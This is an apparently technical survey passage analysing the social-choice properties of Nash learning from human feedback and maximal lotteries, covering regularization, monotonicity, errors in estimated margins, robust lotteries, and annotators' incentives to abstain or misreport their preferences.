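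A weaker form of Pareto efficiency holds exactly. Call q a unanimous improvement on π if every annotator is more likely to prefer q's response than to prefer π's. No policy is a unanimous improvement on the regularized equilibrium if its KL divergence from μ is at most the equilibrium's. Such a policy would win the vote without a larger penalty, so it would beat the equilibrium in the penalized game, which no policy can do. The distortion guarantee described earlier also compares the equilibrium with policies that are no further from μ.

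### When more support lowers a response's probability

As described earlier, maximal lotteries violate monotonicity because extra support for a response can lower its probability. Holliday and colleagues determine exactly how much regularization is needed to prevent this. If annotators have consistent rankings, with or without ties, NLHF is monotonic for every profile and reference policy if and only if the regularization strength τ is at least 1/8. If annotators' comparisons can be inconsistent, the threshold is 3/8.

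Moving x up has two effects. It increases x's margins, which helps x, but it also changes the equilibrium, and x may do worse against the new mixture of responses. The size of this indirect effect depends on sums of the form

M(x, y) + M(y, z) − M(x, z)

multiplied by 1/(2τ). Such a sum is at most 1 in absolute value when rankings are consistent, and at most 3 otherwise. Another factor of at most 1/4 comes from how much the probabilities can respond, which gives the thresholds 1/8 and 3/8. A larger τ shrinks the indirect effect until it can't outweigh the direct one.

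Regularization strong enough to guarantee monotonicity also greatly weakens the influence of majorities. At τ = 1/8, as the table above shows, a 60 per cent majority between two responses multiplies the odds of the preferred response by only 2.2. For majorities to decide the outcome, τ must be far below the threshold that guarantees monotonicity.

To measure how often violations occur, Holliday and colleagues used CoVal, an OpenAI dataset with 1,399 profiles, each containing rankings of four responses by an average of about 17 people. They considered only profiles in which one person could change some response's probability by at least 0.01. At τ = 0.01, about 5 per cent of these profiles had a monotonicity violation of at least 0.01, and at τ = 0.1 none did. The typical violation was between 0.05 and 0.1, but some were larger. In one profile with an even reference policy, a response's probability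 fell from 0.73 to 0.53 when one person ranked it higher. These groups are small, and one person would have less influence in a larger one.

Holliday and colleagues doubt that the axioms that characterize maximal lotteries are more compelling than monotonicity, so they don't think the uniqueness theorem settles whether developers should use NLHF. But they don't conclude that developers should reject it.

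### Continuity and independence

If the share who prefer b to a rises from 49.9 to 50.1 per cent, b's probability in the maximal lottery jumps from 0 to 100 per cent. With KL regularization, an even reference policy and τ = 0.008, it rises from 47 to 53 per cent. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning*, prove that the equilibrium changes continuously with the margins for a broad class of penalties. By the same argument, if no entry of P changes by more than δ, the absolute changes in the responses' probabilities under the KL penalty add up to at most δ/τ.

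*Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* (ICML 2026) proves that regularization improves the axiomatic properties of the maximal lottery, while Borda's rule still fails key axioms when regularized. The paper concludes that social choice theory favours practical NLHF-type algorithms over the standard RLHF objective.

Whether the penalty improves the rule on a given axiom depends on how the axiom is defined, because one name can refer to several requirements. The clearest case is independence. Independence in Brandl and Brandt's sense still holds under the penalty, because the penalized preference between two policies depends only on μ and on how annotators compare the responses those policies can return.

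Contraction consistency also holds, but only vacuously. It applies when the developer removes responses that have zero probability under the chosen lottery. If μ gives every response a positive probability, so does the regularized equilibrium, and there are no such responses to remove. Expansion consistency holds vacuously for the same reason.

Independence, in the sense that adding a response never raises the probability of an existing one, still fails under KL regularization. When Ana, Bob and Carla choose between red and blue with a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, blue has a probability of 16 per cent. Adding green completes the preference cycle and raises blue's probability to one third. Adding green stops raising blue's probability only when τ is above 0.24.

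Regularization improves the rule on uniqueness, reinforcement, continuity and, if τ is large enough, monotonicity, but it makes Condorcet consistency, composition consistency and unanimity hold only approximately. That is a loss for anyone who adopted NLHF mainly because it follows majorities, though often a small one at τ = 0.008. The case against the regularized reward model is more robust, since in the five-annotator example no choice of τ puts the majority's favourite first under an even reference policy.

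### Is the reference policy an extra voter?

The equilibrium equation can also take the form

π(y) ∝ exp([P(y ≻ π) + τ log μ(y)]/τ)

The reference policy thus adds τ log μ(y) to each response's win rate. In the example with a and b at τ = 0.1, a has a head start of 0.22, larger than b's lead of 0.1 among annotators. To reach a probability of one half, b needs the support of 72 per cent of annotators. Without a penalty, adding 44 votes for a to every hundred annotators' votes would have the same effect, turning a 72 per cent majority for b into a tie.

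The reference policy μ differs from a bloc of voters in other ways. A bloc's share of the electorate shrinks as more annotators join, but μ keeps its weight because P records only shares. A 60 per cent majority moves the policy equally far whether it consists of six people or six million. Voters' rankings also don't record how strongly they feel, whereas the advantage μ gives a response grows with the response's probability under μ, without limit. If μ(y) is zero, the policy never returns y, even if everyone wants it, so μ can veto a response, which no minority of voters can do.

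KL regularization resembles a supermajority requirement. Some constitutions can be changed only by two thirds of a legislature, which protects the existing text whoever votes. Regularizing toward the reference policy μ similarly protects what the model already does, but the required majority differs between pairs of responses, and a response that falls short still gets some probability. Regularization therefore violates neutrality, the principle that a rule treats all alternatives alike, but not anonymity, since annotators still count equally.

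Holliday and colleagues consider another interpretation, in which μ is a prior belief and the annotators supply evidence. Under Bayes' rule, updating on two pieces of evidence gives the same belief in either order. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has this property because it multiplies μ by a factor that depends only on the annotators' comparisons. In NLHF, the factor exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ) also depends on the resulting policy, and therefore on where training started. With two responses this dependence cancels out, but they prove that for every τ there are cases with more responses where the order matters.

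### Training in stages

Developers often train a model in several stages and use the result of each as the reference policy for the next. If different groups of annotators supply the data for different stages, the order of the groups can change the final policy. In an example from CoVal with two groups and τ = 0.01, the starting point is a real model that returns one response almost every time. After both stages, the final policy returns a second response almost every time if one group goes first, and a third if the other does.

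At τ = 0.01, between 18 and 21 per cent of CoVal profiles, depending on which model supplied the reference policy, can be split into two groups whose order noticeably changes the result. In at least half of these, some split moves 35 per cent or more of the probability to different responses. These percentages are lower bounds, since Holliday and colleagues checked only some of the possible splits.

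Repeated training with the same annotators gradually removes the KL penalty if τ stays fixed and each stage's result becomes the next reference policy μ. For a and b at τ = 0.1, the first stage raises b from 10 to 23 per cent, the second to 45 and the third to 69. A single stage with a third of the penalty gives the same result as all three. Some recent NLHF-type methods anchor each update to the previous policy.

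Holliday and colleagues also trained language models with an adapted version of Nash-MD and compared the results with the exact equilibria. The two agreed well overall, with some extreme exceptions. In some cases, the exact equilibrium put nearly all the probability on a response with strong support that the original model almost never produced. Training instead moved the probability to another response that was more likely at the start, and changing the training settings didn't fix this. This may be because training rarely compares responses that the policy rarely generates. The reference policy can then have more influence in practice than the equation gives it.

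### Several models that learn from one another

*Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, by Milan Vojnović, extends the penalized game to several models, or agents, with different preference data. One application is a group of institutions that each keep their data private but can see one another's models. In each round, every agent v updates its policy to

new policy(y) ∝ reference(y) × exp(P_v(y ≻ challenger)/β_v)

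Here P_v describes the preferences of v's own annotators, and β_v plays the role of τ. The challenger is the policy against which the agent tests its responses. Both the reference and the challenger can be fixed, or they can be averages of the policies that the agent observes. These two choices determine how the network combines preferences:

| Reference | Challenger | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | Each agent follows its own preferences and ignores the others |
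| Averaged | Fixed | All agents converge on the response with the highest weighted sum of rewards |
| Fixed | Averaged | Agents generally keep different policies, and any weighted mean of them is an approximate maximal lottery |
| Averaged | Averaged | The collective policy, averaged over rounds, is an approximate maximal lottery |

The network version of NLHF combines a fixed reference with an averaged challenger. Its guarantee holds for any choice of agent weights, as long as the same weights are applied to the agents' preferences, so it doesn't determine how much each agent counts. When the reference is an average, an agent's weight is its influence divided by its penalty β_v. Influence is the agent's long-run share of the network's attention, so an agent counts for more if widely observed agents observe it or if its penalty is small.

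In an example from Vojnović, a central agent has a quarter of the influence and values y₀ at 6 and y₁ at 0. Two others share the remaining three quarters and value y₀ at 0 and y₁ at 1. With an averaged reference and a fixed challenger, y₀ wins because 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 exceeds 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. If the challenger is also an average, only win rates count, and y₁ wins. The central agent almost always prefers y₀, but a win rate can't exceed 1, so its margin over one half adds at most 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 in favor of y₀. The others prefer y₁ 73 per cent of the time, which adds 0.75 × 0.23 = 0.17 in favor of y₁.

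The technical settings of such a network impose a voting rule even if nobody chooses one, and they determine which agents have power. When the reference is an average, an agent with faulty data affects the result in proportion to its influence rather than its share of the membership, so one well-placed agent can decide the outcome for a very large network. Vojnović tested the rule for an averaged reference and a fixed challenger on three language models, each trained on a different attribute of human-rated responses. The models arrived at the response predicted by the weighted sum of rewards, whether one agent's extra weight came from a smaller penalty or from more attention.

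## Sensitivity to errors in the estimated margins

Developers estimate the margins from a limited number of comparisons, usually through a preference model that adds errors of its own. Errors in the estimates can change how often the policy returns each response and lower its win rate against the strongest opponent. The policy can change drastically even when this win rate barely falls.

### A limit on the loss

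Suppose no entry of the estimated matrix M̂ differs from the true margin by more than ε, and let p̂ be a maximal lottery for M̂. Against any response y,

Σ p̂(x) M(x, y) ≥ Σ p̂(x) M̂(x, y) − ε ≥ −ε, summed over all x

The first inequality holds because the probabilities add up to one and each margin is off by at most ε. The second holds because p̂ is maximal for M̂. So no response, and therefore no mixture of responses, beats the estimated lottery by an expected margin of more than ε. If every margin is accurate to within 0.02, annotators prefer any given rival to the lottery's output at most 51 per cent of the time.

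The guarantee depends on the largest error, not the average error. Suppose a response z truly loses to every other response by 90 to 10, but a preference model wrongly predicts that it beats each of them by 51 to 49. The equilibrium policy then always returns z. If there are a million other responses and the model predicts every comparison among them correctly, its average error is tiny, but the policy still loses to any of them nine times in ten.

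### How far the lottery can move

In the cycle among twelve annotators, a beats b by 1/2, b beats c by 1/6 and c beats a by 1/3. If b's margin over c shrinks to a smaller positive number β, the rule for three-way cycles gives a, b and c probabilities in the ratio β : 1/3 : 1/2. The lottery therefore tends to (0, 0.4, 0.6) as β approaches zero. If β becomes negative, c beats both rivals and gets probability one. At β = 0, every mixture of b and c that gives c at least 0.6 is maximal, and the lottery jumps from one end of this set to the other as β changes sign.

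Such jumps happen only at margin matrices with more than one maximal lottery, which Brandl and colleagues show to be rare. But a developer whose estimate is close to such a matrix can't tell which side of it the true margins are on. Suppose the estimated margins have b beating c by 0.01 when c actually beats b by 0.01. The estimated lottery then returns b about 40 per cent of the time, though the true lottery never does. Even so, annotators prefer c to the estimated lottery's response only 50.4 per cent of the time.

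As with the three-way cycles earlier, scaling all the margins equally never changes the lottery, because no expected margin changes sign. A cycle of 51–49 majorities therefore produces the same even mixture as a cycle of 90–10 majorities. (Three-way cycles of 90–10 majorities require inconsistent annotators or a faulty preference model, because consistent rankings allow an average majority of at most two thirds.)

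The probabilities in the estimated lottery don't show how reliable the margins are. Suppose annotators are evenly split on every pair among three responses, and different annotators judge each pair. The estimated margins are pure noise, but by Brandl's formula for random games, the estimated lottery still puts all its probability on one response in about three quarters of such datasets.

### Sampling error

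With n independent comparisons of a pair, the standard error of the estimated margin is √((1 − M²)/n), or about 1/√n for a close contest. For 2,500 comparisons, this is 0.02, as large as the margin of a 51–49 majority, so the estimated margin of such a majority has the wrong sign about one time in six.

If the true majorities form a three-way cycle at 51–49 and each pair has 2,500 comparisons, all three estimated margins have the correct sign only about 60 per cent of the time. In nearly all other cases, the estimated majorities contain no cycle, and the policy always returns one response, which loses 51–49 to one of the other two. Reducing the standard error to a third of the margin takes 22,500 comparisons per pair. For a 90–10 majority, 25 comparisons are almost always enough to get the sign right.

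To be sure that every margin is accurate, a developer needs far more data. By a standard concentration inequality, all the margins among m responses are within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ if each pair has

(2/ε²) log(m(m − 1)/δ)

comparisons. For 1,000 responses, an ε of 0.1 and a δ of 5 per cent, this is about 3,400 per pair, or 1.7 billion in total. The resulting policy could still lose to some rival by 55 to 45.

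Much of this effort goes into comparing poor responses with each other. A developer can avoid many of these comparisons by choosing each pair based on earlier results. *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions* (2016) cites a 1997 result that finding a Condorcet winner among n candidates takes 2n − ⌊log₂ n⌋ − 2 majority results. The method runs a knockout tournament, then compares the winner with every candidate it has not yet faced. For 1,000 candidates, this takes 1,989 majority results, while comparing every pair takes 499,500.

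Mixed equilibria are harder to find. In some zero-sum games with n options per player, any method must read on the order of n² payoffs to find one exact equilibrium. *Query-Efficient Algorithm to Find all Nash Equilibria* (Ratliff, 2023) gives a method that needs only about nk⁵ payoffs, ignoring logarithmic factors, when the equilibria use at most k options. For n = 1,000, this is far fewer than the number of pairs when k is 1 or 2, but more than the number of pairs when k is 4.

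Both counts assume that each query returns an exact answer, but a developer observes single noisy choices. With such data, Dudík and colleagues aim only for an approximately maximal lottery. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) describes Sparse Sparring, a method that drops options once the data rule them out of the equilibrium. If the equilibrium is unique and uses s options, the method's total regret after T comparisons is at most about √(sT) plus a constant that depends on the margins, so the part that grows with T doesn't depend on the total number of options. Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff (2023), in *Instance-dependent Sample Complexity Bounds for Zero-sum Matrix Games*, prove that the number of rounds needed to get close to equilibrium depends on the particular game, but their proof covers only games in which one player has two options.

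### Pairs that nobody compares

With a fixed dataset, the developer can't ask for the missing comparisons. One convention, which *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* adopts, is to set the margin to zero for any pair without data. If none of the twelve annotators had compared a with c, a would seem to beat b and tie with c. Always returning a would then be maximal, even though two thirds of the annotators prefer c to a.

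Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026) explain in *Beyond Pessimism* that when a single policy maximizes a reward, the data need only cover the best policy's responses. In a game, the data must also cover comparisons of the equilibrium policy with every possible deviation, because any deviation might beat it. Comparisons between two responses that the equilibrium never uses can be missing. The extra coverage requirement is a disadvantage compared with a reward model, which can infer how two responses compare from their results against others, provided one score per response represents the preferences adequately.

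*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) bounds the loss from learning on a fixed dataset. Its method chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across all preference models that fit the data well. With n comparisons, the loss in the KL-penalized game is at most on the order of √(C/n), where C measures how much larger a model's error can be on the equilibrium policy's contests than on the comparisons in the data.

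Ye and colleagues think C is very large for language models. They considered using responses from a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model to align a 2-billion-parameter one. The average KL divergence between the two was 456, so a typical response from one was around e⁴⁵⁶ times less likely under the other. They conclude that learning the optimal policy from a fixed dataset is unrealistic. However, C depends on how well the preference model generalizes as well as how much the texts overlap, so the divergence may overstate the problem.

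Their alternative is to keep collecting comparisons as the policy changes. In each of three rounds, they retrained the preference model on all the data so far, trained a policy on it, and compared the policy's responses with the best of four samples. The final policy won 78 per cent of comparisons with a policy trained on a fixed dataset. The model that supplied the preference labels also judged these comparisons, but the final policy still did better when GPT-4 was the judge. It won 17.7 per cent of comparisons with a reference model, while the fixed-dataset policy won 9.4 per cent.

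Ye and colleagues also measured how often preference models pick the right response on RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known answers. Their larger model, with 8 billion parameters, was right on 95 per cent of reasoning pairs but only 65 per cent of difficult chat pairs. Finding a Condorcet winner requires only the correct sign on each pair, but a model that makes errors at this rate could easily miss one.

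Ma and colleagues correct a model's predictions using the comparisons that did take place. Let μ be the predicted margin for a pair on some prompt, e the probability that an annotator sees the pair, and Z the recorded result, which is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. The corrected value is

μ + (Z − μ)/e

if an annotator judged the pair, and μ otherwise. Averaged over many similar prompts, the corrected value is right if either μ or e is right. If μ is off by 0.1 and e by 10 per cent, the remaining error is only about 0.01. The correction requires every pair to have some chance of being shown, so it can't help with pairs that nobody ever compares.

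The method was tested on ten language models and 8,742 prompts, with a separate equilibrium over models for each prompt. The strongest opponent's average margin was 0.380 with the correction and 0.398 without it, compared with 0.423 for a single maximal lottery used on all prompts. The correction helped a little, but a margin of 0.380 still means losing by 69 to 31.

### Shifting populations

The margins can also be wrong because the annotators differ from the eventual users. *Robust AI Evaluation* illustrates this with three models and two groups of users. English and Spanish speakers both prefer model 1 to model 2 and model 2 to model 3, but English speakers prefer model 1 to model 3 while Spanish speakers prefer model 3 to model 1. Every margin is 0.6. If the share w of English speakers in the population is below one half, the pooled preferences form a cycle, and the maximal lottery gives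 models 1, 2 and 3 probabilities in the ratio 1 : 1 − 2w : 1. At 49 per cent English speakers, models 1 and 3 each have probability 0.495. At 51 per cent, model 1 is the Condorcet winner and has probability one.

The paper's remedy is a robust lottery, which maximizes the worst expected margin over a whole set 𝓜 of plausible margin matrices:

max_p min_M min_q pᵀMq, with M ranging over 𝓜

For uncertainty about the mix of groups, 𝓜 contains every population that differs from the observed one by moving at most a share ρ of the weight between groups. With ρ = 0, this gives the ordinary maximal lottery. With ρ = 1, any mix is possible, and the developer solves a linear program that maximizes t subject to

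Σ p(y) M_k(y, y′) ≥ t for every group k and every rival y′

When ρ is no larger than the smallest group's share, the program lowers the lottery's average margin against each rival by ρ times the gap between its margins in its best and worst groups.

In the two-language example with ρ = 1, the robust lottery returns model 1 two thirds of the time, model 2 one third of the time, and model 3 never. No rival beats it by more than 60 to 40 in either language, but it loses to model 1 by that margin in both. Always returning model 1 would lose to model 3 by 80 to 20 among Spanish speakers. Robust lotteries also violate population consistency when there are three or more options, because merging two sets of plausible populations can change which population is the worst case.

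The main test used 37,109 votes from 2025 on LMArena, the later name of Chatbot Arena, covering 23 models and prompts in English, Polish, Russian and Chinese. The ordinary maximal lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro. With ρ = 1, the robust lottery mixed it with DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. On held-out votes, a larger ρ raised the win rate in the worst-served language and slightly lowered it in the best-served. The gap between training and held-out win rates fell from about 6 percentage points to 2. The pattern was similar in HUMAINE, a dataset that records annotators' ethnic groups.

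Some of the apparent disagreement between languages may be noise. The five pairs of models with the most disagreement had opposite majorities in 42 to 47 per cent of random pairs of language groups. If every group were evenly split, chance would produce about 50 per cent. There are on average only ten Chinese votes per pair of models, so the estimated margins for Chinese have a standard error of about 0.3. The results on held-back votes are stronger evidence of real disagreement because noise in the training votes would not improve them.

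The paper also proves that robust lotteries limit the loss when a developer estimates the groups' shares from a sample. With four groups, 37,109 votes and 95 per cent confidence, the bound on the losing margin is about 0.10. The theorem assumes that each group's margins are known exactly, which is far from true here. The same lemmas imply a bound half as large for the ordinary maximal lottery, so this theorem is no reason to prefer the robust version.

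### Choosing a remedy

Worst-case optimization is most useful when the prompt doesn't reveal which group a user belongs to. Prompts usually don't reveal a user's politics or ethnic group, but they do reveal the language, so a language model can use a different lottery for each language without compromising between them. A developer also needs enough comparisons from each group, or the worst case will mostly reflect noise in the smallest group's data.

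KL regularization prevents the policy from jumping and makes it depend on the size of the margins. The policy moves by at most the largest error in P divided by τ. Zhang and colleagues show that only errors in win rates against the true regularized equilibrium matter, and that the most an opponent can gain in the penalized game grows with the square of the largest such error. These errors shrink like 1/√n with n comparisons, so the possible gain shrinks like 1/n, faster than in the bound of Ye and colleagues.

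At realistic penalties, however, the protection is weak. The 1/n bound includes a factor of 1/τ³, which is about two million at τ = 0.008. Suppose there are two responses, an even reference policy and a true majority of 51 per cent for a, but the estimated majority is 51 per cent for b. At τ = 0.008, this error raises b's probability from 22 to 78 per cent. At τ = 0.1, the increase is only from 47.5 to 52.5 per cent, but a penalty that strong also reduces the effect of genuine majorities.

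A third remedy is to report all the lotteries that the data can't rule out. If every margin is accurate to within ε, a true maximal lottery has an estimated expected margin of at least −ε against every response. The set of lotteries that meet this condition contains every true maximal lottery, and every lottery in the set has a true expected margin of at least −2ε against every response. Linear programming finds the lowest and highest probability that each response has in this set.

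For the twelve-annotator example with β = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, the ranges are 0 to 7 per cent for a, 0 to 42 per cent for b and 53 to 100 per cent for c. A developer would learn that c should appear more than half the time and a rarely, but not whether b should appear at all. More comparisons between b and c could answer that question. The developer could also choose from the set by another standard, such as closeness to the reference policy or a short list of responses like those of Charikar and colleagues. The calculation requires a list of candidate responses, so for open-ended text it can cover only a sample of the possible responses.

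## Incentives to take part and to report truthfully

An annotator who cares which responses the trained model will give may do better by staying away, or by marking the worse response as better. Whether they gain depends on how they compare lotteries over responses. One standard is average utility. When a developer knows only rankings, theorists often use stochastic dominance, under which one lottery is better only if it has higher average utility for every utility function that fits the ranking. A third standard is pairwise comparison, the assumption behind Brandl and Brandt's Arrow-type theorem. Under this standard, the better lottery is the one more likely to return the response the annotator ranks higher.

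*Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong, 2022) includes an example where the standards give different results. Someone who ranks a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d chooses between b for certain and a coin toss between a and d. The two options are equally good under pairwise comparison, and stochastic dominance doesn't rank them. Under average utility, the choice depends on whether b's utility is above the midpoint between the utilities of a and d.

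### Taking part

Under some voting rules, a person can get a worse result by voting than by abstaining. Suppose a rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise the response with the highest Borda score. Four of eight annotators rank b ≻ a ≻ c, three rank a ≻ c ≻ b, and one ranks c ≻ b ≻ a. Response b beats a but ties with c, so there is no Condorcet winner, and the rule returns a, which has the highest Borda score. If a ninth annotator joins with the ranking a ≻ b ≻ c, b beats both rivals by 5 to 4 and the rule returns b, although the ninth annotator would have got their favourite, a, by abstaining.

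Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that, with at least four candidates and enough voters, every deterministic rule that always elects the Condorcet winner has this fault, known as the no-show paradox. Maximal lotteries avoid it if annotators judge lotteries by pairwise comparison. Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer (2019), in *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation*, give a short proof. Let V be the matrix of majorities, in votes, among the annotators already present. Let v be the newcomer's own matrix, with 1 where they prefer the row's response and −1 where they prefer the column's. Let q be a maximal lottery without the newcomer and p one with them. Then

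pᵀ(V + v)q ≥ 0 and pᵀVq ≤ 0

because p doesn't lose to q in the larger electorate, and q doesn't lose to p in the smaller one. Subtracting gives pᵀvq ≥ 0, so the newcomer is at least as likely to prefer the response from p as the one from q.

The same proof works for a group if v is the sum of its members' matrices. The group can't gain in total by abstaining together, so at least one member does no better when it does. Another member could still prefer that the whole group abstain.

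The guarantee fails under average utility. If Ana, who ranks red ≻ blue ≻ green, leaves the three-person cycle, every mixture of blue and green is maximal for Bob and Carla. Suppose the rule then returns blue for certain. By pairwise comparison, this is as good for Ana as the even mixture of all three colours. But if she values red at 1, blue at 0.9 and green at 0, abstaining raises her average utility from 0.63 to 0.9. A weaker guarantee holds for every utility function, namely that abstaining never gives anyone a lottery that stochastically dominates the one they would get by taking part.

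Brandl and colleagues also prove a converse. Any Condorcet-consistent rule that satisfies the group version, and whose result doesn't change when the whole electorate is copied, must return maximal lotteries. Suppose such a rule returned a lottery that loses to some response x. Take many copies of the electorate, then add equally many annotators with exactly reversed preferences and one who ranks x first. The reversed preferences cancel the originals, so x becomes the Condorcet winner and the rule must return it. But the added annotators, taken together, preferred the old lottery to x, so they would have done better to abstain, which violates the group version. The converse needs the group version because, as Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer (2015) point out in an earlier version of the paper, a rule can satisfy the stochastic-dominance version by returning the Condorcet winner if there is one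 and an even mixture of all responses otherwise.

Taking part never hurts an annotator under Borda's rule either, so none of this gives NLHF an advantage over a reward model that ranks responses by Borda score. Taking part in NLHF also doesn't always help. When 51 per cent of annotators prefer y to y′, one more supporter of y′ changes nothing, whereas under random dictatorship that annotator would slightly raise the probability of y′. Brandt and colleagues prove that, with four or more responses, no rule that treats annotators alike and responses alike can both be efficient in the pairwise-comparison sense and guarantee that taking part benefits everyone who still has something to gain.

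### A lie that helps under any utilities

Multiply the twelve-annotator cycle by ten, so that 40 people rank a ≻ b ≻ c, 30 rank b ≻ c ≻ a and 50 rank c ≻ a ≻ b. In a three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the majority between the other two. One annotator can use this by swapping their top two responses:

| One annotator's report | a over b | b over c | c over a | Lottery over (a, b, c) |
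|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone honest | 60 | 20 | 40 | 0.167, 0.333, 0.500 |
| b ≻ c ≻ a reported as c ≻ b ≻ a | 60 | 18 | 40 | 0.153, 0.339, 0.508 |
| a ≻ b ≻ c reported as b ≻ a ≻ c | 58 | 20 | 40 | 0.169, 0.339, 0.492 |
| c ≻ a ≻ b reported as a ≻ c ≻ b | 60 | 20 | 38 | 0.169, 0.322, 0.508 |

In the second row, the liar's favourite, b, becomes more likely and their last choice, a, becomes less likely. The new lottery stochastically dominates the one from honest reporting, so the liar gains under every utility function consistent with their true ranking. The lie works because the size of the majority for b over c determines the probability of a. In this population, the majority between each person's favourite and second choice determines the probability of their last choice, so members of the other two groups also gain by understating their preference for their favourite over their second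 choice.

The third row is another case of the monotonicity failure described earlier, since *a*'s probability rises when its lead over *b* falls from 60 votes to 58. A supporter of *a* therefore has a reason to rank it second.

If all 120 people used the trick, the reported cycle would reverse and the lottery would be (1/3, 1/2, 1/6). By their true preferences, a would beat that lottery by about 60 to 40.

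### When a Condorcet winner exists

In their comparison of maximal lottery schemes, Brandl and colleagues prove that if the true preferences have a Condorcet winner, no single annotator can gain by lying, as judged by pairwise comparison. This holds even if the lie creates a cycle.

For the ordinary maximal lottery, counting votes shows why an annotator cannot lie to get a lottery they prefer to the true Condorcet winner. Let x be that winner, q the lottery after one annotator lies, and s the probability that q returns something other than x. Since x beats every rival by at least one vote, q's true expected majority against x is at most −s. The lie removes the annotator's true vote from this total and adds a false one worth at most s. If the annotator really preferred q to x, the resulting total would be below zero. Then x would beat q in the reported data, which is impossible because q is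 maximal there.

Whether a voter gains by misreporting also depends on how she compares lotteries. Suppose Carla's true ranking is blue ≻ red ≻ green, while Ana's and Bob's are as before. Red then beats both other colours by two to one. If Carla reports blue ≻ green ≻ red, she creates the same cycle as before and gets the even mixture. A third of the time this gives her blue, which she prefers to red, and a third of the time it gives her green, which she likes less, so she gains nothing by pairwise comparison. But if she values blue at 1, red at 0.1 and green at 0, her average utility rises from 0.1 to about 0.37.

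A reward model lacks even the pairwise-comparison guarantee, since annotators can gain by lying under Borda's rule even when there is a Condorcet winner. In the earlier example with five annotators, red has the highest Borda score although three people prefer blue. If two of those three falsely rank red below green, red's total falls from seven wins to five, and blue comes first with six. The maximal lottery selects blue when everyone reports truthfully.

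Maximal lotteries give much less protection against misreporting when there is no Condorcet winner. Brandl and colleagues prove that if no response ties or beats every other, and every possible ranking appears at least once, someone can always manipulate the maximal lottery. They also generated 2,000 random profiles for each of several electorate sizes, with up to six candidates, and tested every possible lie. As the electorate grew, the share of profiles where a lie helped the voter under all utilities quickly approached the share without a Condorcet winner. Profiles without a Condorcet winner were very rare in the political elections counted earlier, but nobody has measured how common they are for language-model responses.

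### Gibbard's theorem and the trade-offs

Random dictatorship gives nobody a reason to lie, because a person's report matters only if the rule draws that person, and then they do best by naming their true favourite. Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that, with at least three responses, a rule must pick an annotator with fixed probabilities and return their favourite if it is to meet two conditions. The first is that honesty gives every annotator at least as much average utility as any lie, whatever their utilities. The second is that the rule never returns a response that everyone ranks below another. Brandt (2017), in *Rolling the Dice*, notes that a rule fails the honesty condition even if a lie helps only under contrived and unlikely utilities. That objection doesn't apply to the maximal lottery in the example with 120 annotators, where the lie helps under all utilities.

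The theorem assumes that any combination of rankings is possible. *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (2023) considers only profiles with a Condorcet winner. If the number of voters is odd and every response is certain to win under some profile, the truthful rules for these profiles are mixtures of dictatorships and the rule that returns the Condorcet winner.

Other researchers keep all profiles and weaken the standard. Under weak strategyproofness, a lie counts only if it helps under every utility function that fits the true ranking. Three rules compare as follows when annotators have strict rankings over at least four responses:

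| Rule | Can a lie help under every utility function? | Can a lie help by pairwise comparison? | Always returns the Condorcet winner? | Avoids unanimously worse responses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | No | No | No | Yes |
| Maximal lottery | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Condorcet winner, otherwise an even mixture | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Brandt and colleagues show that some of these failures are unavoidable. With four or more responses and an odd electorate of at least five, under every rule that always returns the Condorcet winner, an annotator can sometimes gain by lying, as judged by pairwise comparison. Except in a few small electorates, the same is true of every rule that treats all annotators alike, treats all responses alike, and is efficient in the pairwise-comparison sense. With three responses and no tied majorities, the rule in the last row of the table has all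 the properties named in both results, and annotators cannot gain by lying in this sense.

*Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (Brandt and Lederer, 2024) constructs a large family of weakly strategyproof rules. One such rule gives each response a probability proportional to some power of the number of majority contests it wins, and a higher power concentrates the lottery on the responses with the most wins. Rules in this family can also choose the Condorcet winner with certainty and keep the probability of unanimously worse responses below any chosen positive level. But no weakly strategyproof rule that uses only pairwise majorities and treats all responses alike can make that probability zero for every profile. This limit applies directly to NLHF, which uses only the preference matrix. If annotators may be indifferent between responses, no rule that treats all annotators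 alike and all responses alike can be both weakly strategyproof and efficient in the stochastic-dominance sense.

*Strategy-Proofness of the Randomized Condorcet Voting System* (Hoang, 2017) describes random dictatorship and maximal lotteries as two ends of a trade-off that Haris Aziz, Felix Brandt and Markus Brill established in 2013. Random dictatorship resists manipulation better, while maximal lotteries are more efficient. A developer who chooses the maximal lottery because it follows majorities and finds compromises accepts that some annotators will sometimes have a reason to lie.

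### One strategic annotator in RLHF

RLHF, the usual alternative to NLHF, is also open to manipulation, which sometimes does much more harm there. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies k annotators who each label a fixed set of comparisons. Each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response. To steer the final policy, a strategic annotator labels as if they had different weights.

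MaxMin-RLHF, described earlier, and Pessimistic Social Welfare, which maximizes a cautious estimate of average reward, both fail this test. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case a single strategic annotator can reduce the average utility of the Pessimistic Social Welfare policy almost to zero, even though another policy would come close to the highest possible value.

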